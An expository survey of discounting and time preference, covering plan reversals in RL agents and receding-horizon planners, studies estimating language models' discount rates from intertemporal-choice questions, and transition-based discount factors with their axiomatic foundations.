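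Lesmana and Pun avoid such reversals by training agents to follow an equilibrium policy, which their method finds by working backwards from the last step. They argue that this is useful for an agent that acts on a person's behalf and must keep its plans open to review. In their experiments on choosing investments, they test whether training converges, among other things, but do not count how often agents reverse their plans.

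### Switches that the agent planned

Some simulated agents change their behaviour over time in ways that their designers call preference reversals. In the investment problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, an agent receives a steady income that it can spend for an immediate reward or put into a bank account. The account pays interest as further reward until the agent terminates at an unknown time. The agent trained with non-exponential discounting spends its income at first and invests it later, whereas an agent with exponential discounting never changes its choice.

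The agent switches from spending to investing because the longer it has survived, the longer it expects to live. With a fixed interest rate of 10 per cent and the Gamma belief with shape 2 and a mean hazard rate of 0.5, an agent that has survived until time t expects to live for another 4 + t units of time. Spending one unit of income gives a reward of 1, and investing it gives an expected reward of 0.1 × (4 + t), so investing is better after t = 6. The agent can work this out at the start, so it is following its plan when it switches at t = 6.

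The same numbers produce a real plan reversal if the agent restarts its discount weights at every moment. It then always expects to live for four more units of time, so it values investing now at 0.4 and spends instead. It also plans to start investing six units of time later but never does. Lamont and colleagues' test would not detect this, because the agent's next action always matches its latest plan.

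In the paper's other problem, an agent first goes to a small nearby reward and later crosses to a larger distant one. Movement is penalized, so there is a period in between when the agent's best action is to stay where it is. The risk of termination is still too high for the long journey, and a trip to the small reward would not be worthwhile because the agent would soon have to turn back. The agent takes its later change of direction into account, so the change does not reverse its plan.

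Moghimi and colleagues also report preference reversals, in a simulation of wealth management. The agent is an investor who can buy one goal halfway through the simulation for 100 units of money and another at the end for 150. At each step, it also chooses among 15 portfolios. When both goals are equally valuable, agents buy a goal as soon as they can afford it. When the later goal is worth twice as much, a risk-neutral agent with hyperbolic discounting is substantially more likely than an exponential agent to buy the early goal.

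This difference shows that the hyperbolic agent is more impatient in this setting. An exponential agent with a low enough gamma would also favour the early goal. Testing for a preference reversal would require delaying both goals equally and checking whether the agent's ranking changed. The simulations used 10 or 30 periods, but the longer version also increased the time between the goals from 5 periods to 15, so it did not delay both equally.

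The choice also depends on risk. If both goals were guaranteed in the 30-period version, the late goal would be worth 2000/(1 + 30k) and the early goal 1000/(1 + 15k). The late goal is worth more for every positive k, because doubling the delay reduces a hyperbolic weight by less than half. An agent that gives up the late goal for the early one must therefore be responding partly to the risk that it won't be able to afford the late goal. Strongly risk-averse agents usually secure the early goal under either kind of discounting, so the difference between the two nearly disappears.

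The agents in all three problems are trained to follow committed policies, so they can reverse their plans only through errors in learning or computation.

### Planners with a fixed look-ahead

Many robots and game programs plan a fixed number of steps ahead, act, and then plan again from the new state. Engineers call this model predictive control or receding-horizon planning. For example, *LePlanner* (2026) describes a controller that plans with a learned model of the world, carries out one block of actions, and then replans.

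The agent with a two-step look-ahead showed that a horizon that moves forward with the agent can lead to endless delay. Such a horizon can also cause smaller plan reversals. Suppose a controller must move a cart 100 metres in ten steps, and the energy for each step rises with the square of the distance moved. The plan that uses the least energy is to move 10 metres at every step. After the first step, 90 metres remain. If the controller replans over a new ten-step horizon after every step, it now plans to move 9 metres at a time. After ten steps, the cart still has about 35 metres to go. The controller's model is perfect and nothing unexpected has happened, but the controller has departed from its plan at every step after the first.

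The cart would have arrived on time if the controller had planned for nine remaining steps, then eight, and so on, or if it had carried out the whole plan before making a new one. *AdaReP* (2026) compares controllers that use the same look-ahead but replan at different times. One replans after every action, and another after a fixed number of actions. Two others replan only when a measured mismatch exceeds a threshold or their planned actions run out. With a perfect model, these two would carry out each plan in full.

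Lattimore and Hutter point out that few games reward endless waiting, which helps explain why game programs seldom run into serious trouble. Another likely reason is that these programs don't ignore everything beyond their look-ahead. A chess program scores the position at the end of its search, and this score stands in for the rest of the game. If the scores were always right, even a shallow search would find the best move, and searching again one move later would give no reason to change the plan. In practice the scores contain errors, so a deeper search can overturn a planned move. This is more naturally seen as a search error than as a change in time preference, because the program's goal is still to win.

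Many tasks also end within the planner's search horizon. Once a search reaches the end of a game, the horizon stops moving forward, and the planner acts like an agent with a fixed lifetime. Even before that point, a slightly different look-ahead changes the planner's choice only when two options are close in value.

Plan reversals may also seem rare because few people look for them among all the other changes of plan. According to *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025), robots replan to cope with inaccuracies in their models, so each new plan follows new information. The same is true of *ReHoPER* (2026), in which a language model solves a problem by answering a series of intermediate questions. The paper finds that replanning frequently changes the next question, but the model has just received a new answer.

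*Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion* (2025) uses two measurements that could help separate these cases. To catch plans that have drifted off course, its planner can replan when the state it reaches differs too much from the one it predicted, or when the values of the old and new plans differ too much. If the values differed even though the state was exactly as predicted, new information could not be the cause, and an experimenter could then check whether the search or the discount weights were.

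## Time preferences measured in language models

A planning program uses the discount function its designer gives it. A language model such as GPT-4 has no discount function written into it, so researchers estimate its time preferences from its answers to questions developed for people. These questions offer a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later.

### Fitting a discount rate

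A common test is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which the psychologist Kris Kirby and two colleagues published in 1999. One of its 27 questions offers $31 today or $85 in 7 days. If a sum A due in D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, the two options are equally good when k = (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25 per day. Someone who waits for the $85 therefore has a k below this threshold. The threshold varies across the questions, and the experimenter picks the k that agrees with the most answers.

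A delayed sum loses half its value after 1/k days. Kirby's team found a k of about 0.013 for people who did not use drugs, so a delayed sum lost half its value for them after about 77 days. For people addicted to heroin, k was about 0.025.

This method assumes hyperbolic discounting without testing for it, so it would assign a value of k even to an exponential discounter. The result also depends on the questions. *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (2019) notes that the range of choices offered influences how much people discount.

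### Adding the same delay to both options

Every question in Kirby's test has an immediate option, so the test can't reveal a preference reversal. To detect one, an experimenter must offer the same pair again with an equal delay added to both options. Suppose someone with a k of 0.013 chooses between $50 today and $60 in 30 days. They value the delayed $60 at only $43 today, so they take the $50. If the experimenter moves both payments 100 days later, they value them at $21.74 and $22.30 and prefer the $60. Someone with a k of 0.0025 prefers the $60 both times. This method can therefore fail to detect a hyperbolic discounter unless some of the pairs are close to equally attractive to that person.

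Language models suit this design well. If a new conversation has no memory of earlier ones and the prompt gives no date, the model's answer can depend only on the stated delays. Its preferences are then time invariant in Halevy's sense, so a preference reversal would mean they are also time inconsistent. The model might still keep to a plan if the conversation included a record of it.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, using 1,000 pairs of management decisions for each bias. Each model answered the two versions of a decision separately. In the test for hyperbolic discounting, both rewards come sooner in one version than in the other, and a change of choice between versions counts towards the bias. They report evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the models. A single change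 of choice could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on another try. Reliable evidence requires more changes in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts than in the opposite direction.

### Whether models are more patient than people

Early studies found language models less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger payment up to three years after that. GPT-3.5's choices depended on the delay but not on the amount, even when waiting would have multiplied the payment by 27. GPT-4 responded to the amount but discounted more steeply than people do. It became more patient when it had to explain its reasoning, and both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which don't require a future tense. Goli and Singh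 always placed the earlier payment a month away to avoid present bias, so their study couldn't detect a preference reversal.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the hyperbolic formula to choices with delays from one month to 50 years. It too found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined the shape of the discount function. It asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, then estimated the later sum that each model valued as much as the $1,000 for each delay. If that sum is $2,000, the discount weight for that delay is one half. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's discount weights closely, while an exponential fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general capability, although the main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

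The paper concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic shape doesn't establish this. A hyperbola with a k of 0.1 per month gives money due in 60 months a weight of 0.14, while an exponential with a gamma of 0.99 per month gives it 0.55. The fitted weights assume that $2,000 is worth twice as much as $1,000 at any given time. If extra money were worth less to a model as the sum grew, they would understate the weight it places on the future. Every choice includes an immediate payment, so the results can't show the preference reversals that the fitted hyperbola predicts.

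More recent results suggest patience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's questionnaire to the open-weight models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They instructed both to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The fitted k was 0.0025 for the 4B model and 0.0016 for the 8B model, five to eight times lower than for Kirby's comparison group. A Gemini model and a Claude model also had a k of 0.0016. Because both the models and the questions differ from those in the earlier studies, these results don't show that language models have become more patient over time.

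### The same questions with different amounts

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked for the exact amount at which each Qwen model changed its answer. For each of the 27 questions, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one. They did this once with the model answering in one word and once with it reasoning step by step first.

| Model | Answer | Questions with a switching point | Mean k | Median k |
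|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | one word | 26 of 27 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B | after reasoning | 10 of 27 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B | one word | 8 of 27 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B | after reasoning | 12 of 27 | 0.086 | 0.046 |

The 4B model looks far more patient than people on the questionnaire, but its mean k from the search is 30 times higher, and even the median is above the human figure. The two methods can disagree if, for example, a model ignores the delay and waits whenever the later sum is at least 15 per cent larger. Such a model would answer all 27 original questions exactly as a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.0016 would, because the questions with larger percentage gains also have higher thresholds. The search would give it a k of 0.021 for a delay of 7 days and 0.0009 for 160 days. These models may not follow this rule, but a low, consistent k on the questionnaire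 doesn't prove that a model takes delay into account.

Reasoning reduced the number of switching points for the 4B model and increased it for the 8B model. With reasoning, the 4B model often chose immediate payment however large the later sum was. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, after citing possible inflation as a reason not to wait for a smaller sum. The mean k in the table does not reflect this impatience because it excludes questions without a switching point. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the 8B model's reasoning as more nuanced.

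They treat a missing switching point as a sign of extreme impatience, but a model that always chooses to wait has no switching point either. To get its questionnaire score, the 8B model must have chosen to wait on about two-thirds of the original questions, so many of its missing switching points probably mean that it always waited.

### Rewards that arrive too late

Another experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models take a deadline into account. Each of its 960 prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in 6 months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in 10 years. Most prompts included an instruction to choose the option with the greatest benefit within a stated time, which ranged from one month to 50 years. When that time was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time.

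At these three deadlines, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the 4B model, chose the 10-year option 47, 50 and 53 per cent of the time. The splits were close to even almost entirely because the model usually picked whichever option came first. Swapping the options changed its answer in at least 94 per cent of cases. The size of the later reward made almost no difference.

| Model | Chose the 10-year option at 1, 2 and 5 years | Gave the same answer in both orders |
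|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47%, 50%, 53% | 6%, 0%, 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55%, 82%, 92% | 23%, 65%, 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0%, 1%, 3% | 100%, 98%, 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The full comparison covered 30 models. Most of the open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer chose correctly less than half the time. Only commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

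Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by using a fixed cut-off of ten years instead of reasoning about when the money would arrive. But the correct answer also changes at ten years, because the larger sum can't arrive in time for any earlier deadline. Moving its delivery to three years, for example, would distinguish between the two explanations. The smaller Claude models do show some weakness at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, where their answers depend on the order of the options.

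This experiment tests whether a model can follow a deadline. A model can fail without being impatient, and the failing models often chose the later reward. The prompts without a deadline are closer to a test of time preference. On these, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the 10-year option 94 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 88 per cent, and the order of the options had only small effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 55 per cent of the time overall, but 94 per cent when it came second and 17 per cent when it came first.

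### Changing a model's time orientation

A prompt can sometimes change how patient a model appears. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) asked 12 models to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount in one week that fell from 20 to 13 cents over eight questions. Each model named the question at which it would switch to the later payment. The paper converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, then compared the results when the prompt told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

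The largest possible shift was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close, and some models, including GPT-4o, moved in the wrong direction. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient in the role of finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States did not produce such shifts in any of the 12 models. Because the prompts state the desired orientation outright, the main comparison partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

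Using several methods, Rios-Sialer and colleagues located the activity involved in choosing between short-term and long-term options mainly in the upper half of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Adding a fixed pattern to that activity made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones, but stronger changes made the text incoherent. The same part of the network also carries information about errors in earlier reasoning, so it isn't specific to time preference. The tests measured how short-term or long-term the model's answers were and did not estimate the discount parameter k.

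### Preference, imitation or format

These results could mean that a language model has a time preference of its own. *Utility Engineering* gives some general support for this. The largest models' answers to open-ended questions matched the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time, and rewording the questions or changing the option labels had little effect on GPT-4o's overall rankings. But these tests covered many kinds of outcomes and did not measure whether the discounting results were equally stable.

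A model may instead be imitating what people write about such choices. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek to explain its answer, it replied that it had simulated a likely human response, and it mentioned research on hyperbolic discounting. Imitation could also explain why more capable models fit a hyperbola better, since they may reproduce human patterns more accurately. Telling either Qwen model to answer as a heroin user raised its k on the questionnaire by about 60 per cent, and Kirby's human results also showed a higher k for heroin users. The unusually low values of k are evidence against a model imitating ordinary people's choices, though it might be imitating financial advice.

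A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. In one example from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the 4B model wrote that it would prefer $14 today but then chose to wait.

The format of the questions explains much of the smaller models' behaviour. Their answers change with the order of the options, and their estimated k changes with the method. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) estimated how often models would wait for different delays and premiums. A consistent discounter should wait more often when the premium is larger and less often when the delay is longer, but most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't show this pattern. A k fitted to such answers doesn't describe a consistent time preference.

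Format can't fully explain the strongest models' results, because those models respected the deadlines in either order. It is still unclear whether they have a time preference or imitate one. If they have one, their discount rates should be similar across formats, and the preference should also affect what they do when their own actions have delayed consequences. None of these studies tested the effect on actions, because the models only answered questions and never had to wait for a reward.

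### Why a fitted k does not reveal gamma

Gamma applies to the time steps in training, not to the delays described in a questionnaire. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose between $50 today and $60 in 30 days. The model writes "now" or "later", and a grader scores the answer immediately. Both answers take one step, so any gamma gives their scores the same weight, and the model learns whichever answer the grader scores higher.

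The simulated agents that Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested with the adjusting-delay procedure differed from language models because each delay put actual steps between an action and its reward. Their gammas therefore determined how long they would wait. A language model also learns much of what it knows about money and waiting by predicting text, before any reinforcement learning, and that training uses no gamma. There is no way to convert a k per day into a gamma per step, because a day mentioned in a prompt doesn't correspond to any particular number of training steps.

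A low gamma could still make a language model short-sighted in long tasks. To test this, an experimenter could train copies of the same model with different gammas and give them tasks in which an early sacrifice earns a larger reward many steps later.

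## Discounting that depends on the state or the transition

Transition-based discounting can lead the robot to choose the long, safe corridor over the short, risky ledge, which a discount function that depends only on delay can't do. Its discount factor can vary with the state, the action and the next state. With a factor of 0.8 for each step on the ledge and 0.98 for each step in the corridor, the reward's weight on each route equals the robot's chance of reaching the reward by that route.

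### The return and its Bellman equation

Let γ(s, a, s′) be the factor for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. If the agent's next transitions have the factors γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, its return is

r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + …

Each reward's weight is the product of the factors that the agent meets on the way to it. The Bellman equation keeps its usual form:

V(s) = E[ r + γ(s, a, s′)V(s′) ]

The discount factor now stays inside the average because it can depend on the next state. With rewards of 4, 6 and 8 and factors of 0.5 and then 0.9, the return is 4 + 0.5 × 6 + (0.5 × 0.9) × 8 = 10.6. The return from the second step is 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2, and discounting it by 0.5 and adding the first reward gives the same total, 4 + 0.5 × 13.2 = 10.6.

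The agent keeps to its plans even though the discount factor varies, because each factor is tied to a transition rather than to the delay from the present. Suppose the agent can take 10 points now or go through three more transitions, with factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, to reach 15 points. The 15 points are then worth 10.26, so it prefers to wait. Two transitions earlier, with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 still ahead, both values are multiplied by 0.45, which gives 4.50 and 4.62, so the agent still prefers the 15 points. In the terms of *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, this discounting is multiplicative along every path.

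Plan reversals don't occur when chance leads the agent to branches with different discount factors, either. The agent chooses separately in each branch, and the best choice there doesn't depend on how much the branch counts in the total. If a branch has a factor of zero, the agent is indifferent in advance to what it will do there, so any later choice is consistent with its plan.

### Ending an episode with a factor of zero

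*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) uses transition-based discounting to separate an environment's rules from an agent's task. A task consists of a reward function, a discount factor for each transition, a set of policies to consider, and an "interest" function that gives the importance of each state. Two robots in the same office can then have different tasks without two models of the office.

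Researchers usually treat episodic tasks, which end and start again, separately from continuing tasks. They often model the end of an episode as a final state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing, although in practice the program moves the agent back to the start. White instead lets the agent go directly from the last step of one episode to the start of the next and gives that transition a discount factor of zero. Rewards in the next episode then don't count towards the current one's return, and the same learning algorithm works for both kinds of task.

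White's example has three states in a row. The agent starts in state 1, moves left or right, and receives a reward of −1 per step. Moving right from state 3 ends the episode and returns the agent to state 1. This transition has a discount factor of 0, and all the others have a discount factor of 1. If the agent always moves right, states 1, 2 and 3 have values of −3, −2 and −1, so each value is minus the number of steps remaining in the episode.

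A factor that depends only on the state the agent enters would give wrong values here. The table shows the values of three moves if the agent moves right at every later step.

| Where the factor is 0 | Right from state 2 | Left from state 2 | Right from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the move from state 3 to state 1 | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| On every move into state 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| On every move into state 3 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

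With a discount factor of 0 on every move into state 1, turning back from state 2 seems better than finishing the episode. White proves that adding an intermediate state on each transition can fix this, but a task with n states and m actions may then need as many as mn² + n states, which is 21 instead of 3 in this example.

When some discount factors equal 1, values are finite only if the agent keeps encountering factors below 1. Suppose an agent goes round a loop of three states, earning 1 per step, and the factors are 1, 1 and 0.5. The value at the start of the loop satisfies V = 3 + 0.5V, so V = 6. If all three factors were 1, the value would be infinite.

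White's condition is that the policy has some chance of taking a transition with a factor below 1. The proof also assumes that the policy can lead from any state to any other. Without that assumption, the agent could take such a transition once and then enter a loop where every factor is 1. With finitely many states and no factor above 1, it is enough that from every state the agent has some chance of later taking a transition with a factor below 1. A policy that always moves left in White's chain fails this test, and its value is minus infinity.

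White also tested several discount factors on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off. Turning adds a small penalty, which doubles when the passenger is on board. The best route to the passenger therefore depends on which way the taxi will have to face afterwards.

With a discount factor of 0 at the pickup, the taxi ignored the second half of the trip. It made fewer penalized turns before the pickup but more afterwards, for a total reward of −8. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it found the best route and earned −7.7. When White instead gave a factor of 0 to the state of being at the pickup point with the passenger on board, the taxi never delivered the passenger. It kept leaving that point and coming back, because each return cut off all later penalties.

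In theory, a constant gamma should also lead to the best route, but rounding errors hid the small differences between routes, and with several values of gamma the taxi did not even reach the passenger. These failures show that a badly placed discount factor can change the agent's goal, but not how a designer should choose a value such as 0.1 for a new task.

### Predictions, options and logical goals

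A general value function predicts the total of any chosen signal, not just the reward, until some event. Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced these functions in 2011 to let an agent store knowledge about its environment. White suggests that the taxi could predict whether it will hit a wall. Suppose the signal is 1 when a move leaves the taxi where it was and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0 after such a move and at the end of the trip, and 1 everywhere else. If the taxi has a 10 per cent chance of hitting a wall and a 10 per cent chance of finishing at each step, then its value V satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.8V. This gives V = 0.5, which is the probability that the taxi hits a wall before it finishes.

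Options are policies that an agent follows for several steps, such as walking to a door. Each option has a set of states where it can start and a probability β(s′) of stopping in each state s′. White treats an option as a separate task with a discount factor of 1 − β(s′). If the agent always stops at the door and nowhere else, the option's value is the total reward up to the door. The discount factor also varies for an agent that chooses between options, because options can last different numbers of steps. With a gamma of 0.9 per step, rewards after a two-step option are multiplied by 0.81, and those after a five-step option by 0.59.

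A designer can also specify a task in formal logic, for example by requiring a robot to keep returning to a charging station forever. A constant gamma gives early visits more weight, which isn't part of the requirement. Suppose instead that each visit earns a reward of 0.01 and has a discount factor of 0.99, while every other step earns nothing and has a factor of 1. The total after n visits is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, however long the robot takes between them, and it approaches 1 only if the visits never stop.

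The discount factor for a visit must be close enough to 1, or a policy that stops visiting can be worth more than one that will probably visit for ever. Suppose each visit earned 0.1 and had a factor of 0.9. A policy that made 30 visits and then stopped would be worth 0.96, while a policy with a 90 per cent chance of visiting for ever and a 10 per cent chance of never visiting would be worth 0.90. With the original numbers, the first policy is worth 0.26 and the second is still worth 0.90.

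### Whether rational preferences require a constant gamma

These uses show that varying discount factors are convenient. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks whether a rational agent needs them. Pitis considers preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from there. These preferences are assumed to satisfy seven axioms and not to depend on the time or on earlier events, although the state itself may include a record of the past.

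| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | An agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. |
| Negative transitivity | An agent that does not prefer A to B, or B to C, does not prefer A to C. |
| Independence | An agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to the same lottery between B and C. |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lotteries between A and C are better than B and others are worse. |
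| Irrelevance of unrealisable actions | Two policies are equally good from a state if they produce the same behaviour from there. |
| Dynamic consistency | The agent ranks plans for what follows an action in the same way before and after taking the action. |
| Horizon continuity | Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another has a utility that approaches the utility of never switching. |

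The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They imply that the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility. They also fix the utility scale except for its zero point and unit, which are the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Now consider one state and one action. The agent can assign utilities to all the plans that could follow the action, either before or after taking it. By dynamic consistency, both sets of utilities rank the plans, and all lotteries between them, in the same way. They can therefore differ only by a constant and a positive multiple:

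U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Here Π is the policy that the agent follows after the action. The constant R is the reward and the multiplier Γ is the discount factor. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action.

### The cliff example

Pitis gives an example of preferences that satisfy all seven axioms but don't fit any constant gamma. An agent walks forever along a cliff, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up.

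| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| High path for ever | 50 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 |
| Low path for ever | 100 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step, then jump down twice | 60 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, wait one step, then jump down | 70 |

On the high path, waiting one step reduces the utility from 70 to 60, which is halfway to the utility of staying there forever, 50, so the discount factor for that step is 0.5. On the middle path, waiting one step reduces the utility from 80 to 70, which is an eighth of the way to 0, so the factor is 0.875. Because the two factors differ, no constant gamma can fit both paths.

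If we choose a gamma of 0.9 and fit the rewards to the plans that end on the low path, each step on the high path gets a reward of −3 and each step on the middle path gets −2. Staying on the high path forever is then worth −30 and staying on the middle path forever is worth −20, so the middle path has the higher value even though the agent prefers the high path. Refitting the rewards with any other gamma below 1 also puts the middle path ahead by 10.

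This error doesn't affect the best plan. Pitis proves that for any gamma below 1, a designer can find rewards that make the correct policy optimal and give it the correct value. With a gamma of 0.9, the agent on the high path correctly jumps down twice. But if a landslide closes the low path, the agent chooses wrongly. Under the original preferences, staying on the high path is worth 50, while moving to the middle path for good is worth −2. With the fitted rewards, the agent values these options at −30 and −20, so it jumps to the middle path.

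A constant gamma can therefore be enough if the agent finds the best policy and its options don't change. The proof calculates the rewards from the utilities of the best policy, so the designer must already know those utilities. Pitis also points out that a general-purpose agent may never find the best policy, in which case its ranking of the other policies matters.

One objection is that an agent never chooses between prospects that start in different states. To compare them, Pitis imagines a choice behind a "veil of ignorance", before the agent knows which state it will be in, but accepts that such preferences are hard to measure. The cliff example is less open to this objection because each of its two conflicting factors comes from comparing plans that start on the same path.

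### The disputed axioms

Independence excludes some goals that designers may have good reason to adopt. Suppose a designer wants as much reward as possible but limits average damage to 1. Option A gives a reward of 5 with damage of 1, while option B gives 10 with damage of 2, so only A is acceptable. Then replace each option with a coin toss between it and doing nothing. The toss with A gives an average reward of 2.5, and the toss with B gives 5 with average damage of 1. Both tosses are acceptable and the one with B is better, which violates independence.

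In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give a similar example and conclude that such constraints can fall outside their account of goals, but they don't argue that the constraints are irrational.

Dynamic consistency also fails for some attitudes to risk. In another of their examples, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it wants to maximize the average total reward minus three times the variance of the total, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received. The total is then always 1, for a score of 1, whereas always choosing 1 scores 0.75. The best choice therefore depends on a past reward that has no effect on the rewards still available. Bowling and colleagues respond by including the past reward in the state, as Moghimi and colleagues do for their risk-averse agents.

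A third difficulty arises when an agent serves several people or goals. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers an agent that values play and work. Play gives a reward of 0.5 per step with a gamma of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 per step with a gamma of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Total value |
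|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. If the agent restarts its weights at every step, it makes this plan each time and never works, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and rank two prospects equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them. The expected-utility axioms and the indifference condition make the combined value a weighted sum of the individual values. Dynamic consistency then requires the combined discount factor to equal each individual's factor, which is impossible if the individuals' factors differ.

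Pitis solves this by adding one number per goal to the state, such as the goal's current weight. After one step of play, the weight of play relative to work falls from 1 to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Playing once more before working is then worth 2.98, less than the 3.00 for working immediately, so the agent starts work as planned. Each goal's discount factor still depends on the transition, but the combined rewards now depend on history.

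### Later axioms for rewards and discounting

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) replace some of Pitis's axioms with a simpler condition, memorylessness, which means that past events don't change how the agent ranks what can follow from its present state. They consider preferences between lotteries over finite sequences of transitions, and also assume the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They prove that these conditions hold exactly when utility can be calculated by giving each transition a reward and a positive multiplier on the utility of everything after it. Fixing every multiplier at 1, so that utility is a plain sum of rewards, requires a stronger axiom.

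Bowling and colleagues examine Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Their additional axiom requires that when the same transition t comes before two possible futures, A and B, the difference in utility between them is multiplied by a factor γ(t), which can range from 0 to 1. If A has a utility of 10, B has a utility of 6 and γ(t) is 0.5, putting t before both reduces A's advantage from 4 to 2.

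They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the four expected-utility axioms exactly when a reward and a discount factor for each transition can represent them. A version of the theorem is also available in the proof-checking language Lean. They also prove that if the discount factor can be any non-negative number, the new axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to memorylessness, which doesn't involve discounting. The new axiom therefore doesn't simply assume the conclusion, even though it contains γ(t).

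On this account, the discount factor is part of the goal. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that computes it from preferences. If experiencing a transition once is worth 10 and twice in a row is worth 18, the second time adds only 8, so the factor is 0.8. Preferences also determine whether the task is episodic, discounted or undiscounted. The designer can still hide the factor from the agent by multiplying each reward by the earlier factors before sending it. The agent then only has to add up the rewards, but each reward depends on the path so far.

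Pitis objects to starting from preferences between completed sequences, as both of these papers do. People often judge a sequence partly by what could have happened. For example, they may think badly of a drunk driver's journey even if everyone got home safely. A prospect includes the risk because its outcome is still open, but it is harder to ask people about their preferences between prospects.

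### Factors above one

White and Bowling and colleagues limit the discount factor to at most 1, but Pitis's axioms allow larger values if discounting wins in the long run. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the cliff's high path slips to the middle path half of the time, and that the factor for each attempt is 1.2. If the agent then jumps to the low path, its utility satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80)

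This gives 182.5, which is finite because an attempt keeps the agent on the high path only half the time, and 1.2 × 0.5 is less than 1.

Earlier derivations by Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein ruled out discount factors above 1 by requiring every sequence to have bounded utility, including endless repetition of the same action. Pitis replies that an agent doesn't need preferences about sequences that can't occur, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening move forever.

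Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, note that many economic models let people's patience vary with the state of the economy. Some models of very low interest rates let the discount factor temporarily rise above 1, for example to 1.02. Stachurski and Zhang replace the usual condition for dynamic programming to work, γ < 1, with eventual discounting, which requires that for some number of steps, the expected product of the discount factors is below 1 from every starting state.

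Under this and some standard technical conditions, they prove that a best policy exists, its value satisfies the Bellman equation, and repeated Bellman updates converge to this value. A single update may increase the error. For example, if the factor alternates between 1.05 and 0.9, an error can grow by 5 per cent in one update, but after two updates it is at most 94.5 per cent of its original size.

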